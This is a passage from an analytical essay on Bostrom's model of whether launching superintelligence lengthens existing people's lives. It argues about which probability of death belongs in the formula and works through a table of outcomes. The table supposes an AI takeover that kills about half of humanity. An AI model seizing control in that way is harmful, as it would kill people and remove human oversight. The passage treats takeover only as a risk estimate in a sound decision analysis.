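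Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, for example. He also argued that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences are the same. He added that a lottery to choose the survivors would give everyone an equal chance but extremely unequal results, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

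These replies give reasons to reject the killing without rejecting every risky launch. They also show that people can't decide which launches to accept by calculating average life expectancy. The problem comes from adding up years across people, which the total view also does. A person-affecting theorist doesn't have to do this, and could say that each person who dies has a complaint that no number of extra centuries for someone else can outweigh.

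### Which probability belongs in the formula?

The formula uses a probability of death, which Bostrom defines as the chance of AI causing human extinction, or more generally the expected share of people who die. But some published estimates, such as the 25 percent median in the 2026 Summit survey, also include permanent disempowerment. Bostrom adds that people could accept a higher probability of launching a misaligned superintelligence, plausibly as high as 100 percent on his assumptions, because some or all of them might survive it.

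Treating such an estimate as the risk of death can reverse the answer. In the cautious version of the model, a successful launch raises life expectancy from 40 years to only 60. A forecaster might put the chance that launching would cause an existential catastrophe at 40 percent, and think that any such catastrophe would be an AI takeover. She accepts Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, and expects the survivors to live comfortably for another 40 years.

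| What happens to an average person | Probability | Years of life if she treats every catastrophe as death | Years of life if she separates death from survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch succeeds | 60 percent | 60 | 60 |
| They die in a takeover | 20 percent | 0 | 0 |
| They survive a takeover | 20 percent | 0 | 40 |
| Life expectancy after launching | | 36 | 44 |

If she enters 40 percent as the risk of death, launching appears to shorten the average life from 40 years to 36. If she separates death from survival, launching lengthens the average life to 44 years. On this calculation, her mistake would lead her to reject a launch that is good for existing people by the model's standard.

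Mistakenly treating every catastrophe as death matters less when a successful launch would give people 1,400 years. The average is then 840 years instead of the correct 848, and launching looks far better than never launching with either figure. The 40 percent figure is also close to correct for deciding how long to wait, because survivors who live only 40 more years have lost nearly everything that a later, safer launch might have given them. But if the AI gave survivors of a catastrophe 1,400 years too, and they lived well, the correct figure would be 20 percent.

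Published estimates can also be too low for this purpose. The formula uses the risk if someone launches superintelligence, but survey respondents often estimate the chance of a catastrophe by a certain date, which includes the possibility that nobody builds it by then. If a forecaster gave a 25 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone by 2100, and a 50 percent chance that someone would launch it by then, her estimate of the risk of death given a launch would be 50 percent.

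People who hold the total view can make the opposite mistake by using a probability of death to measure the loss of humanity's potential. In the table's example, the expected share of people killed is 20 percent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe is 40 percent. At the rate Bostrom gave in 2003, eliminating a 20 percent risk would justify a delay of about 200 million years, and eliminating a 40 percent risk would justify about 400 million.
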